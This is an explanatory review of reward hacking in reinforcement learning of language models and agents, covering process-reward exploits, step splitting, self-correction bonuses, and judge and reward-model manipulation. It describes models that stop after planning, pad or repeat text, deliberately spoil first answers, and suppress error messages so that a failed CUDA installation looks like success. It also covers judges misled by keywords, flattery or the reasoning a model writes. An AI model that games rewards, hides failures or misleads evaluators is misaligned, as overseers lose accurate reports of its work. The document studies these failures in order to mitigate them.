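Reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards across steps. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested this by training an evaluator on human judgments of individual solution steps, then using its scores to train three small Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 maths problems.

One answer from training had nine steps. The first three planned the solution and the other six carried it out, four of them with errors. The table shows the evaluator's score for each step and the training signal under two rules for combining the scores. A positive signal makes a step more likely in future. Under the sum rule, a step's signal is the total of the scores from that step to the end.

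| Step | Evaluator's score | Signal with the sum | Signal with a softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solution) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solution, wrong) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solution) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solution, wrong) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solution, wrong) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
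| 9 (solution, wrong) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Training on the sum makes all three planning steps more likely and all six solution steps less likely, including the two correct ones. The model can therefore learn to plan and then stop. In this example, the scores for the planning steps alone total 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the full answer.

The trained models did just that. Asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, one model wrote seven steps that named useful identities and ended with an instruction to add up the results, but it never calculated anything. Training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five maths benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. Training collapsed just as early when the reward also included a check of the final answer for a tenth of the problems.

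### Taking the minimum

Developers also use process reward models to pick the best of several finished answers, and there they usually rate each answer by its worst step. Cheng and colleagues carried this rule over to training, so that the model maximises the expected value of min(r₁, …, rₙ). If step w has the lowest score, the return from step t is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, since it helped lead there, and later steps get nothing. To avoid changing the rest of the training code, they transform each score and then add up the results as usual:

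rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

The transformation gives low scores more weight, and as T approaches 0, all the weight moves to the lowest score. The last column of the table uses T = 1. With T = 0.1, the value used for training, the nine transformed scores sum to −0.66, close to the true minimum of −0.70.

A sum of step scores can grow with every extra step, whereas their minimum stays within the range of a single score. In the nine-step answer, the softened minimum makes every step less likely, especially the first wrong one. Training with this rule was much more stable. The next table gives average accuracy, in percent, on the five benchmarks. "Both" means the evaluator's scores plus answer checks for a tenth of the problems.

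| Model | Before training | Evaluator's scores only | Answer checks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

On one benchmark, runs that used the evaluator's scores also needed about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy of runs that used answer checks. But the table shows the best saved version of each model, so it leaves out any later decline. The advantage of combining both signals is also less certain than it looks, because for Qwen2.5-Math-7B it shrinks from 4.0 points to 0.6 without AMC23, one of the five benchmarks.

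Taking the minimum of the step scores delayed exploitation but did not end it. Around training step 270, the model trained on the evaluator's scores alone began to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all, and the same failure appeared in every run of this kind. The evaluator scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score cannot reflect that no solution follows. A polite remark contains no mathematical error and gets a high score, which is also the minimum because there are no other steps. Checking answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this, because an empty reply fails the check.

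Another exploit came from the baseline, the typical score that training subtracts from an answer's score to judge whether it was better than the model's other attempts. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the other attempts' average score per step from each step's score. If that average is 0.1 and two answers each total 0.5, a two-step answer ends up with 0.3 and a five-step answer with 0. The model learned to leave out the blank lines that separated steps, so that a whole solution counted as one step. Computing the baseline per token, with a fixed maximum length, removed this bias toward fewer steps.

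### Repetition

A learner can easily add high-scoring steps by repeating good material. *Stop Summation* describes a training run that used the softened minimum, answer checks and doubled process scores. The run collapsed at step 365, four steps after long, repetitive answers first passed the answer check. Counting such answers as wrong hardly helped, because the model switched to repeating itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

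*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports the same pattern with two other kinds of process reward model. Scores rose quickly and accuracy fell as the answers filled with repeated content. The pattern was weaker with the paper's own evaluator, which ties the score of each step to the final outcome.

Evaluators can also learn to exploit the scores they are trained on. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a judge to write critiques and rewarded it for matching human ones. The paper first measured recall, the share of the human points that the judge covered. Recall never falls when a judge writes more, and the judge learned to write far too many critiques. The paper then switched to a measure that also penalises superfluous points. After longer training, the judge repeated the same critique over and over, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward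 fell. In response, the paper changed the prompt of the model that measured similarity so that it checked for repeated arguments first.

### Splitting and merging steps

An average does not grow without limit as steps are added, but the number of steps still matters because extra correct steps dilute an error. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a language-model evaluator that comments on each step, marks it correct or incorrect, and ends with a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. They compared four ways of using this output. The table shows accuracy averaged over three maths benchmarks.

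| Reward | Use of the step marks | Exploit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | none | appending a solved problem | 41.13% |
| Step-augmented | adds the share of correct steps | splitting steps | lowest of the four |
| Global step reward | adds a reward per step, divided by the number of steps | merging all steps into one | 41.19% |
| Selective advantage | ignores steps whose mark disagrees with the outcome | splitting steps | 44.0% |

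For comparison, training on checked final answers reached 38%. Two of the three benchmarks have 30 problems each, so solving one more problem on either adds 1.1 points to the average. Selective advantage's lead therefore equals about three problems on those benchmarks.

The step-augmented reward shows the effect of splitting most clearly. If the evaluator marks k of n steps as correct and gives a verdict y of 1 or 0, the score is

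0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

A failed solution with three correct steps and one wrong one scores 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30. If the model splits each correct step into four, 12 of 13 steps are correct and the score rises to about 0.37, although the solution still fails.

The training method magnifies this small gain. It takes the scores of 16 solutions to the same problem, subtracts their average from each, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all 16 solutions fail, and the half that are split score 0.37 while the rest score 0.30. The split solutions then get a training signal of +1 and the others get −1, the same signals they would get if the scores were 1 and 0. If the score were based on the verdict alone, all 16 would score 0 and training would not favor any of them.

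In the experiment, the number of steps and the training reward rose together. After 80 training steps, the model solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps. After 270, it took 39 steps to reach the same correct answer, using nine for work that had previously taken two. Splitting steps can help even when the solution is correct, because a step that the evaluator wrongly marks as incorrect then lowers the score less. One such mark lowers it by 0.021 points with 19 steps and by 0.010 with 39.

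Selective advantage, which ignores correct steps in failed solutions and wrong steps in successful ones, led to even longer solutions when it had no step penalty. The evaluator marked few steps as wrong in very long solutions, so those that failed received almost no penalty.

The global step reward pushed the model the other way, toward fewer steps. The model put its entire solution inside one pair of step tags, though only when trained without a step penalty. In a solution with K steps, each correct step earns 1/K and each wrong step loses 1/K. The method subtracts the average step reward μ from each step's reward, divides by the standard deviation σ, and adds up the results. The first step of a fully correct solution therefore gets a step signal of (1 − Kμ)/σ. With μ = 0.2, that is 0.8/σ for a one-step solution and −1/σ for a ten-step solution. The same bias led the models in *Stop Summation*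 to leave out their blank lines. Rahman and colleagues instead explain that a single correct step earns the full 1 point while each step of a longer solution earns less, but those smaller rewards also add up to 1.

Appending a solved problem can raise the score whether or not the evaluator marks individual steps. In one case, the model answered a problem about walking speed incorrectly, then added a simple matrix multiplication and solved it correctly, and the evaluator gave the whole text a score of 1. Within 50 to 100 training steps, two versions of the evaluator were giving nearly every solution full marks, while accuracy on the test problems fell close to zero. The same happened at about step 400 with a third version, which gave only a verdict without checking individual steps.

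The evaluator had been judging the wrong part of the text, and Rahman and colleagues corrected this with simple format rules. A solution scores zero unless it has exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. With these rules, the verdict-only reward reached 47.4% on a wider set of six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on checked answers.

It can also matter when the step scores are combined with the outcome. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to buy products in a simulated web shop. With the outcome reward alone, it succeeded in 76.6% of tasks. Adding the step rewards to the outcome reward before comparing attempts raised this to 81.3%, while comparing attempts separately on each reward and then combining the results raised it to 89.1%. Liu and colleagues suggest that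 separate comparisons prevent exploitation, but they ran each variant only once and did not demonstrate an exploit.

### Paying for improvement

A reward can also depend on how the score changes from step to step. For example, an agent that edits a document could earn points equal to any increase in a judge's score from one draft to the next. If drops are ignored, lowering the score from 0.9 to 0.1 and then restoring it earns 0.8, and the agent can repeat this indefinitely. If drops are subtracted, the loss cancels the gain and the cycle earns nothing.

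Researchers encountered this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. The learner earned a reward for riding towards its goal but lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles.

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add to a task. The safe form is the one that Toro Icarte and colleagues later used with reward machines. Given a potential Φ for each state, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal, a move from s to s′ earns an extra

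F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over T steps, the discounted sum of these rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

When each step's reward is the change in potential Φ, the undiscounted rewards sum to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) because the intermediate potentials cancel. This total is zero for any route that returns to its starting point. If only gains are rewarded, losses no longer offset them, so a learner can accumulate reward by repeating a loop in which the potential rises and falls.

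The last potential still depends on where the agent ends up, so every terminal state needs a potential of zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any extra reward for transitions that is not potential-based may make a worse policy optimal, unless it only rescales the original reward.

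*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) contrasts potential-based shaping with rewards written by language models, which usually lack its safe form. A bonus that the agent can earn at every step may favour longer episodes or a delayed finish. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate like this, but it can still change which route scores best.

Potential-based shaping preserves the objective of a task that already has a trustworthy reward, but it does not make a judge trustworthy. Suppose the only reward comes from shaping, with the judge's rating of each draft as the potential. If the potential drops to zero at the end, every sequence of edits earns the same total reward, so the agent has nothing to learn from. If the final draft keeps its rating, the total reward is that rating minus the original draft's rating. The agent can then no longer gain reward by cycling between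 drafts, but it can still exploit any flaw in how the judge rates the final draft.

The cancellation also assumes that a state has the same potential each time the agent returns to it. A judge whose scores depend on earlier drafts may break this assumption. If it rates a restored draft at 0.95 instead of 0.9 because the previous draft was much worse, the detour earns 0.05. Treating the whole history as the state makes the formula valid, since the two ratings then belong to different states. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the detour then adds nothing to the total reward.

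*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which uses a language model's ratings as the potential, notes that the policy-invariance theorem does not guarantee any speed of learning. A bad potential can steer exploration away from useful states and slow learning by any amount, even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

### Spoiling the first answer

Training a model to correct itself can also reward a fall followed by a recovery. The model answers a question, looks again and gives a second answer. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let the reward include a bonus for improvement:

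r₁ + r₂ + a(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − a)r₁ + (1 + a)r₂

Suppose the model could answer correctly both times. If it does, it scores 2. If it gives a wrong answer first, on purpose or through training, and then a correct one, it scores 1 + a. A wrong first answer therefore raises the score only if a is greater than 1.

The bonus penalizes losses as well as rewarding gains, but it lacks the safety of potential-based shaping because the model chooses its own starting point by writing the first answer. In potential-based shaping, the agent has no control over the starting potential. Adding a reward for the change from no answer to the first answer, a(r₁ − 0), would fix this. The total would then be r₁ + (1 + a)r₂, and a wrong first answer would always lower it by one point. The same calculation applies to longer conversations if the reward depends on how much later turns improve on earlier ones.

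SCoRe, a self-correction method from 2024, uses a bonus of this kind. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained models with their own implementation of it and set a to 10. An honest model that is right twice then scores 2, while one that spoils its first answer and gets the second right scores 11. For a model whose first answers are right half the time, spoiling them would raise its average score even if the second answer's success rate also fell, as long as it fell by less than 41 percentage points.

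SCoRe partly protects against this. In the first stage of training, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would write. The bonus starts in the second stage, when the penalty on changes to the first answer is weaker.

Abbasloo and Cheng also developed a method in which a model answers a question, argues against its answer, judges whether the objection's answer is right, and then gives a final answer. The model earns 1 point for a correct first answer, 0.4 for a correct judgment, and 1 for a correct final answer, or 2 if both the first answer and the objection's answer were wrong. It loses 0.5 if it gives up a correct first answer or rejects a correct objection and ends up wrong.

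| First answer | Objection's answer | Final answer | Ruling | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | right | right | 2.4 |
| right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0.5 |
| wrong | right | right | right | 1.4 |
| wrong | wrong | right | right | 2.4 |

A model that reliably defends correct answers cannot gain by deliberately getting its first answer wrong. But a model that often gives in to bad objections might do better by starting with a wrong answer and accepting a correction, since that scores 1.4 instead of 0.5.

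The concern was not hypothetical. Abbasloo and Cheng report that they had already seen this exploit in their codebase, so they tested for it. They compared first-answer accuracy across nine benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Their method | Training on single answers | SCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3% | 55.6% | 54.1% | 55.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 27.0% | 36.9% | 37.0% | 32.9% |

The method raised first-answer accuracy about as much as training on single answers did, so there is no sign of spoiling. A before-and-after test alone could have missed some spoiling, because general improvement could hide it.

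SCoRe's result on Gemma is harder to interpret. Its first answers improved less than those of the other methods, and 4.8 to 5.4% of them had format errors, compared with less than 2% elsewhere. Mild spoiling could produce this pattern, but accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.7 points across training runs, and nothing similar appeared with Qwen3-8B. Abbasloo and Cheng do not attribute the pattern to the exploit.

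They also checked whether the model copied the objection's answer. The final answer matched it in 69% of cases when the reward covered only the first answer, and in 39 to 42% when the reward also covered the ruling. A model that rejected every objection would also have a low match rate, so the reward penalises rejecting a correct one. The trained Qwen3-8B still accepted fewer good objections. When its first answer was right and the challenger was wrong, it ended with the right answer 89% of the time, up from 53%. When the challenger was right and the model's first answer was wrong, that share fell from 84% to 53%.

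## How do learners exploit what a judge has already seen or been told?

The rewards for self-correction relied on answer keys to check each answer. Many evaluators have no answer key and must infer what happened from a log, a transcript or a series of drafts. A learner can then raise its score by changing that evidence instead of improving its work.

### Scoring a belief about what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem for agents that learn from human comparisons. The agent sees the full state, but the person who compares its trajectories sees only observations, such as the log of a computer terminal. After an observation history O(τ), the person gives each trajectory τ′ that could have produced it a probability B(τ′ | O(τ)). If G(τ′) is the true return of τ′, the return that the person perceives is

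G_obs(τ) = Σ B(τ′ | O(τ)) G(τ′)

with the sum running over all τ′. The true reward in this model depends only on the current state, but the perceived return depends on the whole log, because a later message can change what the person makes of an earlier gap.

If each state always produces the same observation, a standard reward model with unlimited comparisons learns the perceived return G_obs, up to a constant, instead of the true return G. Training then maximises J_obs(π), the average perceived return, while the designers want a high J(π), the average true return.

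Lang and colleagues call the amount by which G_obs exceeds G the overestimation error, and the amount by which it falls short the underestimation error. They use these to define two failures, relative to a reference policy:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs.
- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower J. It gives the person a more accurate picture but does worse work.

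Neither definition requires any intent to deceive. Lang and colleagues prove that if the policies that maximise J_obs and J differ, in the sense that neither is optimal by the other's standard, the first must show at least one of these failures relative to the second. This follows from the identity

J_obs = J + average overestimation − average underestimation

A policy with a lower J can reach a higher J_obs only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls.

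### Hiding errors in a terminal log

In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1 to the user. It may then try to install CUDA, a software toolkit that needs those drivers. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add a command that suppresses error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. The user dislikes hidden failures, so hiding one subtracts another 1.

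If the log mentions only the drivers, the user can't tell whether the agent stopped there, for a return of 1, or hid a failure, for a return of −5. Let q be the probability that the user gives to a hidden failure. The perceived return is then

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−5) = 1 − 6q

A failure that appears in the log has a return of −4, so hiding failures looks better than reporting them whenever q is below 5/6. The table shows two cases.

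| Policy | True return, 50% chance of success | Perceived return, q = 0.5 | True return, 10% chance of success | Perceived return, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first case, training favours hiding errors, which is deceptive inflation. In the second, the agent should stop after the drivers, but a distrustful user would then suspect a hidden failure, so the agent gets a higher perceived return from attempting an installation that will probably fail visibly. This is overjustification. Making the user more suspicious does not solve the problem, because when the chance of success is above zero but below one third, standard training never produces an agent that stops, whatever the user believes. When Lang and colleagues trained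 agents on simulated choices in this example, the agents' behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted.

### When the true return can be recovered

The results so far assume that the learning algorithm treats the user's choices as if the user had seen everything. If developers know B, they can instead look for a return function that explains the choices given what the user believed. This recovers the true return, up to a constant, if no other return function would lead to the same choices.

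Adding a function D to the true return leaves the user's choices unchanged if D averages to zero under the user's belief after every possible log. The true return is recoverable if D = 0 is the only such function that also arises from some reward on states. Lang and colleagues write this condition as ker **B** ∩ im **Γ** = {0}, where **B** averages returns over the user's beliefs and **Γ** turns rewards into returns.

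The CUDA example fails the test. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the user's choices can be used to infer only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the user considers both equally likely, a value of 10 for each fits the choices as well as 110 for success with errors suppressed and −90 for success without suppression. A learner that settled on 110 and −90 would suppress errors even with a perfect model of the user's beliefs.

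In a second example, the agent installs Python, worth 1, and may then try to install NumPy, a numerical library worth another 5. A failed attempt lowers the return by 1 and always appears in the log. A successful one appears only if the agent asked for verbose output, which then lowers the return by 1. Suppose that half of attempts succeed and that, when the log shows no attempt, the user sees only a 10% chance that NumPy was installed silently. Trying a silent installation then has a true return of 3 but a perceived return of 0.75. Trying a verbose one has a true and perceived return of 2.5, so standard training picks it. The choices do determine the true return here, because every log but one has a single explanation, and those logs fix the remaining values.

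Modelling the user's beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four simulated settings across the two examples, and standard training never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because the theory predicted that the true return would remain ambiguous. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return.

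Knowing the beliefs at all is the harder condition to meet. Nobody forms a belief about the full state of a complex system, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the features that matter to them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this idea.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that hand-written belief models do not carry over to open-ended language tasks. They instead train a monitor to read the agent's full trajectory and write a critique. A fixed verifier scores the critique, and the agent loses a multiple of that score. In the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success, a penalty of more than 2 per hidden failure would make hiding errors score lower than logging them. Li and colleagues prove that the agent does not deceive at any equilibrium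 if the penalties outweigh the gains from deception and the verifier's errors are too small to rank a false critique above a true one. In tests with three small models, their method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26.0% more than the best alternative.

A judge's evidence also includes what an agent writes about its own work. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's written reasoning can mislead judges of web tasks even when its actions stay the same.

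### When author and judge share a history

A judge's evidence can also include its own earlier feedback. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used the same language model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, as both author and judge, with different instructions for each role but the same rubric. They started from 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, the judge gave comments and scores from 1 to 10, and the author rewrote the essay in response. The model's weights never changed, so only the text in the prompts could raise the scores.

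Three people graded each version of an essay without seeing its history, and nobody graded two versions of the same essay. A separate copy of the judge, which Pan and colleagues call the offline judge, also graded each version without its history.

With GPT-3.5, the scores from the judge in the loop rose and then levelled off. The human scores did not rise with them, and fell in the last round. The gap between the two depended on how many earlier rounds each role could see.

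| Rounds the author saw | Rounds the judge saw | Gap between judge and human scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | clear |
| 3 | 3 | clear, and larger |
| 1 | 3 | not significant |
| 3 | 1 | not significant |

The amount of context alone can't explain this pattern, since the gap was clear when both roles saw one round and not significant when one of them saw more. But each setting had only 23 essays, so a gap that is not significant could still be real.

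The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ones. The same essay earned more points from a judge that had seen the earlier drafts and feedback, so the comparison resembles a test that holds an output fixed and changes only its history. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge are vulnerable to the same shortcuts because they are the same model. This cannot be the full explanation, because the offline judge is also the same model and its scores were not inflated. The judge in the loop may have anchored on its earlier scores or given credit for following its advice, but neither possibility explains why the gap shrank when the judge saw three rounds and the author saw one.

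GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and human scores for its essays rose in the later rounds. For GPT-3.5, grammar and punctuation was the only part of the rubric on which people also saw steady improvement. Their scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one round or fell.

### Newer evidence on self-judging

Later experiments with different designs have tested parts of this explanation. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) inserted 150 errors into 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real.

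| Review | F1 score |
|---|---|
| New session, with only the finished work | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| New session, with the work and the original instructions | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

A review in a new session was clearly better than a second review in the original session, but not significantly better than a single review in the original session. Song first reported an advantage over all three alternatives, then withdrew two of those claims after excluding a run whose records could not be confirmed as the model's own output. The raw output of the other runs is also missing, so these results only weakly support separating author and judge.

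Judging answers in a separate session also does not prevent exploitation once the model that writes them can be trained. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen3 model on its own verdicts about its answers to school maths problems. The judge saw the question and the answer but no reference solution. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. After training, judges from other model families also accepted wrong answers more often, and a panel of three judges unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

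When told to recompute the answer, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's, it accepted 1.2%, even with the candidate's answer still in view. The judge had been anchoring on the candidate's answer, and no earlier drafts were involved.

Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. The gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, and it was only 9 percentage points when the model could reason and got 84% right before training. Committing first also requires a judge that can solve the problem and a problem with one correct answer, which an essay doesn't have.

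*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same failure late in training. At first, a model that evaluated its own solutions became more accurate. It then learned to write wrong solutions that made the evaluator answer "Yes", and accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts prevented this.

Rewriting prompts can also exploit a judge without changing any weights. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program rewrote prompts to raise a judge's score. The judge gave higher scores when certain keywords appeared, so the program changed the prompt to make every explanation begin with a fixed preamble full of them. The preamble added no meaning but raised the score.

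### Replies that need no history to exploit the judge

Many exploits in conversation work within a single reply, although conversation seems like a natural place for exploits that build up over several turns. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict what a person would say next in a written conversation. A judge compared each prediction with the real reply and awarded up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the relevant information.

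| Model | Judge's score at the end of training | Average log-probability of real replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | −3.56 |
| Trained on the judge, no written reasoning | about 1.4 | −4.4 |
| Trained on the judge, with written reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 |

A lower log-probability means the model assigns less probability to the real replies. In blind comparisons, people preferred the original model's reply to the real one 36.5% of the time. They never preferred a reply from either model trained on the judge. Those models wrote long, overly accommodating replies full of affirmations and side details. A check for missing information does not penalise extra material. Similarly, appending a solved problem earned full marks from a judge of maths solutions.

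### Dynalize and the counselling experiment

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tracked such habits through training and tested three ways to stop them. In their main task, counselling, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient, and a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences scored it. A second task was writing short stories, with a reward model trained on readers' preferences.

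They measured quality separately with two benchmarks. In MindEval, the model holds ten-turn conversations with 50 simulated patients, and a language-model judge rates the conversations from 1 to 6. EQ-Bench Creative Writing scores stories from 0 to 100.

Their own method, Dynalize, adds penalties to the reward while training is under way:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores. It looks for bad habits among the replies that scored above the average for their prompt.
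2. It describes each habit as a penalty. At most one new penalty takes effect at a time, and only if the habit appears in replies to at least two prompts and no existing penalty covers it.
3. A smaller model checks every reply against the active penalties, and each match costs 0.5 points.
4. A penalty lapses when none of the sampled replies triggers it any more.

Suppose two replies to the same patient score 1.2 and 0.9. If a penalty for asking several questions at once lowers the first reply's reward to 0.7, training favours the second.

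The next table compares Dynalize with training on the reward model alone. "Late" is the average over steps 150 to 200, the last quarter of training.

| Benchmark and its judge | Reward model alone, peak | Reward model alone, late | Dynalize, peak | Dynalize, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, GLM 5.2 | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Counselling, Kimi-K3 | 3.85 | 3.59 | 4.13 | 4.05 |
| Counselling, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.90 | 3.40 | 4.13 | 4.04 |
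| Stories, GLM 5.2 | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward-model score kept rising while counselling quality fell from 3.69 to 3.39. Late in training, this run had a higher average reward-model score than Dynalize (1.00 against 0.92) but a lower benchmark score. Measuring from the best checkpoint exaggerates any decline somewhat, but Dynalize dropped only 0.08 by the same measure.

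GLM 5.2 also wrote the penalties and simulated the patients, so its ratings might have favoured replies that avoided the habits it had penalised. The other two judges' ratings of the same conversations showed the same pattern. But all three judges are language models, and the benchmark is still a proxy for the opinions of patients or clinicians.

The exploits were mostly stylistic habits. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. At the end of training on the reward model alone, replies triggered more than four of the 20 penalties on average, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize. This comparison is biased in Dynalize's favor because it trained against the same penalties. The benchmark's rating for natural, unformulaic language fell the most, from 3.29 at the peak to 2.52, while clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54. In the other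 task, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

Opening one reply with "Okay" is harmless, and a reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot detect that most replies open that way. Baldo and colleagues therefore tested whether giving the reward model the policy's own earlier turns would help.

### Letting the reward model see earlier turns

In this version, the model wrote up to four replies in a conversation, with another language model playing the patient. The reward model scored each reply given everything said up to that point, so it could now penalise repetition. The reward for the conversation was the average of these scores.

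The same decline occurred. Counselling quality rose at first and then fell while the reward-model score kept climbing. With Dynalize, quality stayed high.

Some of the penalties were the same as before, including those for asking several questions at once and for giving the patient a choice between ready-made answers. A judge can recognise either habit in a single reply, so many of the exploits need no history of the policy's own turns. The method makes such habits easier to find because its instructions for writing penalties ask for flaws visible in one reply. The method could miss an exploit that only shows across a whole conversation.

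Some of the 13 penalties from the multi-turn run concern earlier messages. One covers replies that delay the point by repeating details the patient has already given, and another covers replies that do not follow from the patient's last message. No penalty in this run targets casual openings such as "Okay". The reward model may have discouraged these openings once repeated uses appeared in its input, but the missing penalty is weak evidence that they were rare.

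### Retraining the reward model

To try to train out the reward model's known flaws, Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new comparisons from the counselling run. Each paired a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalty with a reply to the same prompt that triggered at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 training examples and trained a new reward model.

The new reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. The quality of a policy trained on it again rose and then fell while the score went up. Most of the penalties Dynalize found in a run with the new reward model differed from the earlier ones. Many of the original exploits had padded the replies, while the new ones included one-word farewells, such as "Night.", that ignored what the patient had shared. Dynalize again found a penalty for asking several questions at once, so retraining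 had not removed all the known exploits.

Test accuracy could not have revealed this problem. It measures how well the reward model ranks ordinary pairs of replies, while training pushes the policy towards whatever unusual replies the model overrates. Even after the scores for one set of overrated replies are corrected, the policy can learn to produce others.

Dynalize again did better than training on the new reward model alone, because its penalties can change as the policy does. It requires an extra check of every reply by a language model, and it acts with some delay. Until a penalty for them took effect, replies that began with "Okay" spread just as they had without Dynalize.

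## What do robots learn when video judges score them?

A vision-language model scores a robot from camera images and a written instruction, such as "open the middle drawer". Unlike in the counselling experiments, researchers can measure the intended value without using another judge, because a simulator records exactly which objects moved.

### From frames to a score

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents an evaluator of the same name, trained on more than a million videos of robots and people. The evaluator receives eight frames of a video. After each frame, it estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1 and the probability that the task is complete. Each estimate can use only the current and earlier frames.

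The progress labels for successful demonstrations come from elapsed time. Frame t of T gets the label t/T, so the fourth of eight frames counts as half done. Failed attempts have no such labels, so Liang and colleagues also trained the model to predict which of two videos does the task better. The worse video may be a real failure, a successful video paired with an instruction for a different task, or a successful video that partly runs backwards, with progress labels that fall. Every video has eight frames, which keeps the model from treating length as a sign of quality.

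*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model of the same name that gives a whole video one score from 1 to 5. The scores are based on the final state. A 5 means that it meets every requirement, and a 1 means that nothing relevant to the goal has changed. Most robot datasets contain few failures, so Lee and colleagues created failure examples by pairing successful videos with instructions the videos do not fulfil, and by cutting videos off early. In tests on a real robot arm, training on RoboReward's scores raised success at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%, and at moving a toy monkey onto a towel from 5% to 50%. Training on a person's scores raised success to 90% and 75% respectively.

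Other evaluators use less or more of the past. The progress model in *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) scores the current frame, sometimes comparing it with the first frame. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) give their evaluator the first frame, the most recent frames and its own previous estimate, so its score for a scene can depend on the score it just gave. To limit that bias, they left the previous estimate out of some training examples.

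### Progress through errors and recovery

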